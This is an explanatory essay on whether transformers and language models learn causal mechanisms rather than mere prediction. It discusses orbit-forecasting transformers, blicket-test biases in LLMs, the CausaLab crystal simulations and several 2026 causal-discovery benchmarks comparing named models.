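A network can also predict very accurately without representing the mechanism behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems.

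They then trained the network further, on a small sample, to predict a different quantity, the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force from the two masses and the distance between them, so a network that already represented these should have learned it easily, but this network's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to match the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of these formulas the force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

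In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network could use.

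| Past positions visible | Accuracy (R²) of reading the force from the network's internal activity | Accuracy of reading the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The difference makes sense given the physics. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply approximately that

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

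To predict the next position, a network that sees only two positions therefore needs the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise, and the networks that saw more positions made more accurate forecasts.

Prediction alone favours the ellipse when orbits are undisturbed. But if a passing star knocks a planet into a new orbit, the old ellipse is useless, while the rule based on force works again once two new positions are available. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that models that learn the force rule would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their measurements show that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network would use it to learn a new task, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

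Limiting the network to two positions is a kind of prior, and the researchers chose it knowing it suits gravity. The result supports Bengio's view that a learner may need a built-in preference to find the mechanism. But the preference that helped was for explanations that depend only on the recent past, rather than for causal explanations in general.

### Which causal hypotheses language models favour

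A language model may also prefer some causal hypotheses to others. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the blicket test, which psychologists developed for children. A machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all of them together.

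In a text version of the test, models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could move objects on and off the machine for up to 32 steps, then had to identify the blickets. With eight objects, there are 2⁸ possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, giving 512 hypotheses. A program that always chose the most informative move found the blickets every time under either rule. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally worse under the "and" rule. Some sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent that moved objects at random.

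Poor exploration explained only part of the models' errors. When the models received the program's records instead of their own, they all did better under the "and" rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. The others drew wrong conclusions even with enough evidence to find the right answer.

In another test, the machine stays off with A alone and with B alone, but lights up with A and C together. Either A and C are both needed (the "and" rule) or C is enough by itself (the "or" rule). Both rules predict these results with certainty, so the results don't change the odds between them. A learner that starts with odds of nine to one in favour of "or" will give A a 10% chance of being a blicket, while one that starts with even odds will give it 50%. Most of the models favoured "or", even when earlier trials had suggested an "and" rule. Adults have the same bias, but four-year-olds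 in the same situation usually concluded that A was a blicket.

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the prior. They had a model write many hypotheses as short programs, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. The model then chose moves to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and a computer ran each program to check it against the results. The models did better as the number of hypotheses rose from 16 to 96, and the gap between the two rules disappeared.

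To correct this bias, the models needed to spread their probability more evenly over the causal hypotheses. Giving causal hypotheses more weight, as Bengio proposes, would not have corrected it, because the "and" and "or" rules are both causal and have the same graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine. A description-length prior would not help much either, because "A and C" takes about as long to write as "A or C".

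However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prior, because the new procedure also gave the model an explicit list of hypotheses and checked each one automatically. A longer list is also more likely to include the true rule.

### Predicting one crystal from another

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of prediction with causal discovery. Language models work in a simulated laboratory on "Planet X", where hidden equations connect properties of crystals such as radiation, temperature and resonance frequency. Each task uses a new set of equations, so a model cannot rely on remembered facts.

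The model starts with records of earlier crystals and can experiment on another one. It must then predict the frequency of a different crystal, whose other properties it can see. The same equations govern all the crystals, but the crystals' values differ, so copying a frequency from the records won't work. At each step, the model writes its current hypothesis, including the arrows of the causal graph and an equation for frequency.

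The interventions are soft, meaning that a variable still depends on its causes after a model sets it. Suppose temperature equals a base value plus twice the radiation. If the base is 10 and the radiation is 5, the temperature is 20. If a model then sets the temperature to 30, only the base changes to 30, so the temperature becomes 40.

Yang and colleagues score the graph with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reported arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the model reported. F1 is

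2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true graph has nine arrows and a model reports three, all correct, its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. The table shows scores for GPT-5.2-high, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, averaged over tasks with six variables.

| Evidence available | Frequency correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
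| 5 records and up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| up to 20 interventions, no records | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The detailed scores for the first result suggest that GPT-5.2-high's graph was incomplete rather than wrong, though *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, a summary by members of the team, describes the result as "The right number, the wrong graph." With 20 records, every arrow the model reported was correct, including all the arrows into frequency, and so were their coefficients. It left out about two thirds of the arrows, all between other properties. It didn't need those for the task, because it could see the other properties of the new crystal. Records without interventions may not have been enough to determine the missing arrows.

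The high accuracy is not strong evidence of causal reasoning either. In the standard tasks, frequency has no noise and does not affect any other property, so the all-variable predictor and the causal predictor are the same. Ordinary curve fitting can find the frequency equation from 20 records because it has at most six unknowns (five coefficients and a constant).

The missing arrows would matter to anyone planning an intervention. Suppose radiation raises temperature by 2 per unit, temperature raises frequency by 3 per unit, and radiation has no direct effect on frequency. Raising radiation by one unit then raises frequency by 6. A model with only the equation for frequency would predict no change, since radiation does not appear in that equation. GPT-5.2-high found many more of these arrows when it could intervene, as the theory predicts.

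The written hypotheses may also understate what the model had worked out. On tasks with four variables and only three interventions to learn from, GPT-5.2-high predicted every frequency correctly, but its F1 for the arrows into frequency was only 0.32. It could hardly have predicted so well without a good equation, so it probably didn't write down everything it used.

GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, often stopped too early. It left about half of its interventions unused, whether or not it solved the task. In failed attempts, its final hypothesis matched 45.6% of the data it had collected, compared with 90.8% in successful ones. Asking it to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%. Supplying it with well-chosen interventions raised its accuracy to 90%, but its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.73. It seems to have used the extra data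 to fit the frequency equation rather than to work out the rest of the graph.

### Models released in late 2026

Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could find the direct causes of an outcome with limited observations and experiments. A controlled experiment changes one variable and holds the others fixed, so that an indirect cause does not look like a direct one.

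GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in every system in one fixed set. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted and succeeded in 60% and 53% of cases. Three more ran none until the researchers gave them a written five-step procedure, and then succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases.

Across all the models, Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute 94% of the classified errors in linear systems to the choice of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, identified the causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers gave it results from controlled experiments, and in nine when the experiments were uncontrolled. Because every variable was visible, the models could instead have identified the causes statistically. In 80% of the linear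 cases that the researchers could check, a model already had enough observations to do this but never made the calculation.

GPT-6 Astra's success does not show that predicting text is enough to learn these skills. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, many language models in use have also had interactive training, in which they produce answers and receive feedback. A test of the finished model cannot separate the effects of text prediction from those of interactive training.

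Results from other comparisons are mixed. In one table of *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal data analysis, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the tests and the older GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a standard statistical algorithm recovered causal graphs with an F1 of 0.43, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.32, random graphs 0.24 and GPT-5.4 0.23. Deb and colleagues regard these results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

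Even the strongest models have trouble when they must choose their own experiments. In *ACED* (2026), Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues simulated failing systems such as greenhouses and data centres. Each has about 25 controls, and a model may run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. The researchers assign the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses helps little. GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of the systems, and in 43% it also explained the fault correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% of the systems, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

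In some of these systems, a hidden factor reverses the correlation, so past data suggest moving a control in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56% of these, about the same as its overall rate, so it was not simply following correlations. It usually failed after finding a useful control and the right direction to move it. It tested such a move in 89% of systems, but tried a working combination and setting in only half. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results, because the model saw only the latest result and its own notes each turn. When it could see the full history, the share of systems it both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56%.

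Answering a specific causal question is much easier. In a related test by Chen and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of such questions correctly but repaired and explained fewer than 4% of the failing systems.

A simple program repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested the most promising ones. Correlations can therefore be a good guide to which experiments to run, even for a program that starts without a causal model. But the program was poor at identifying the mechanism, and it could not repair systems with two independent faults, of which GPT-6 Astra repaired only 6%.
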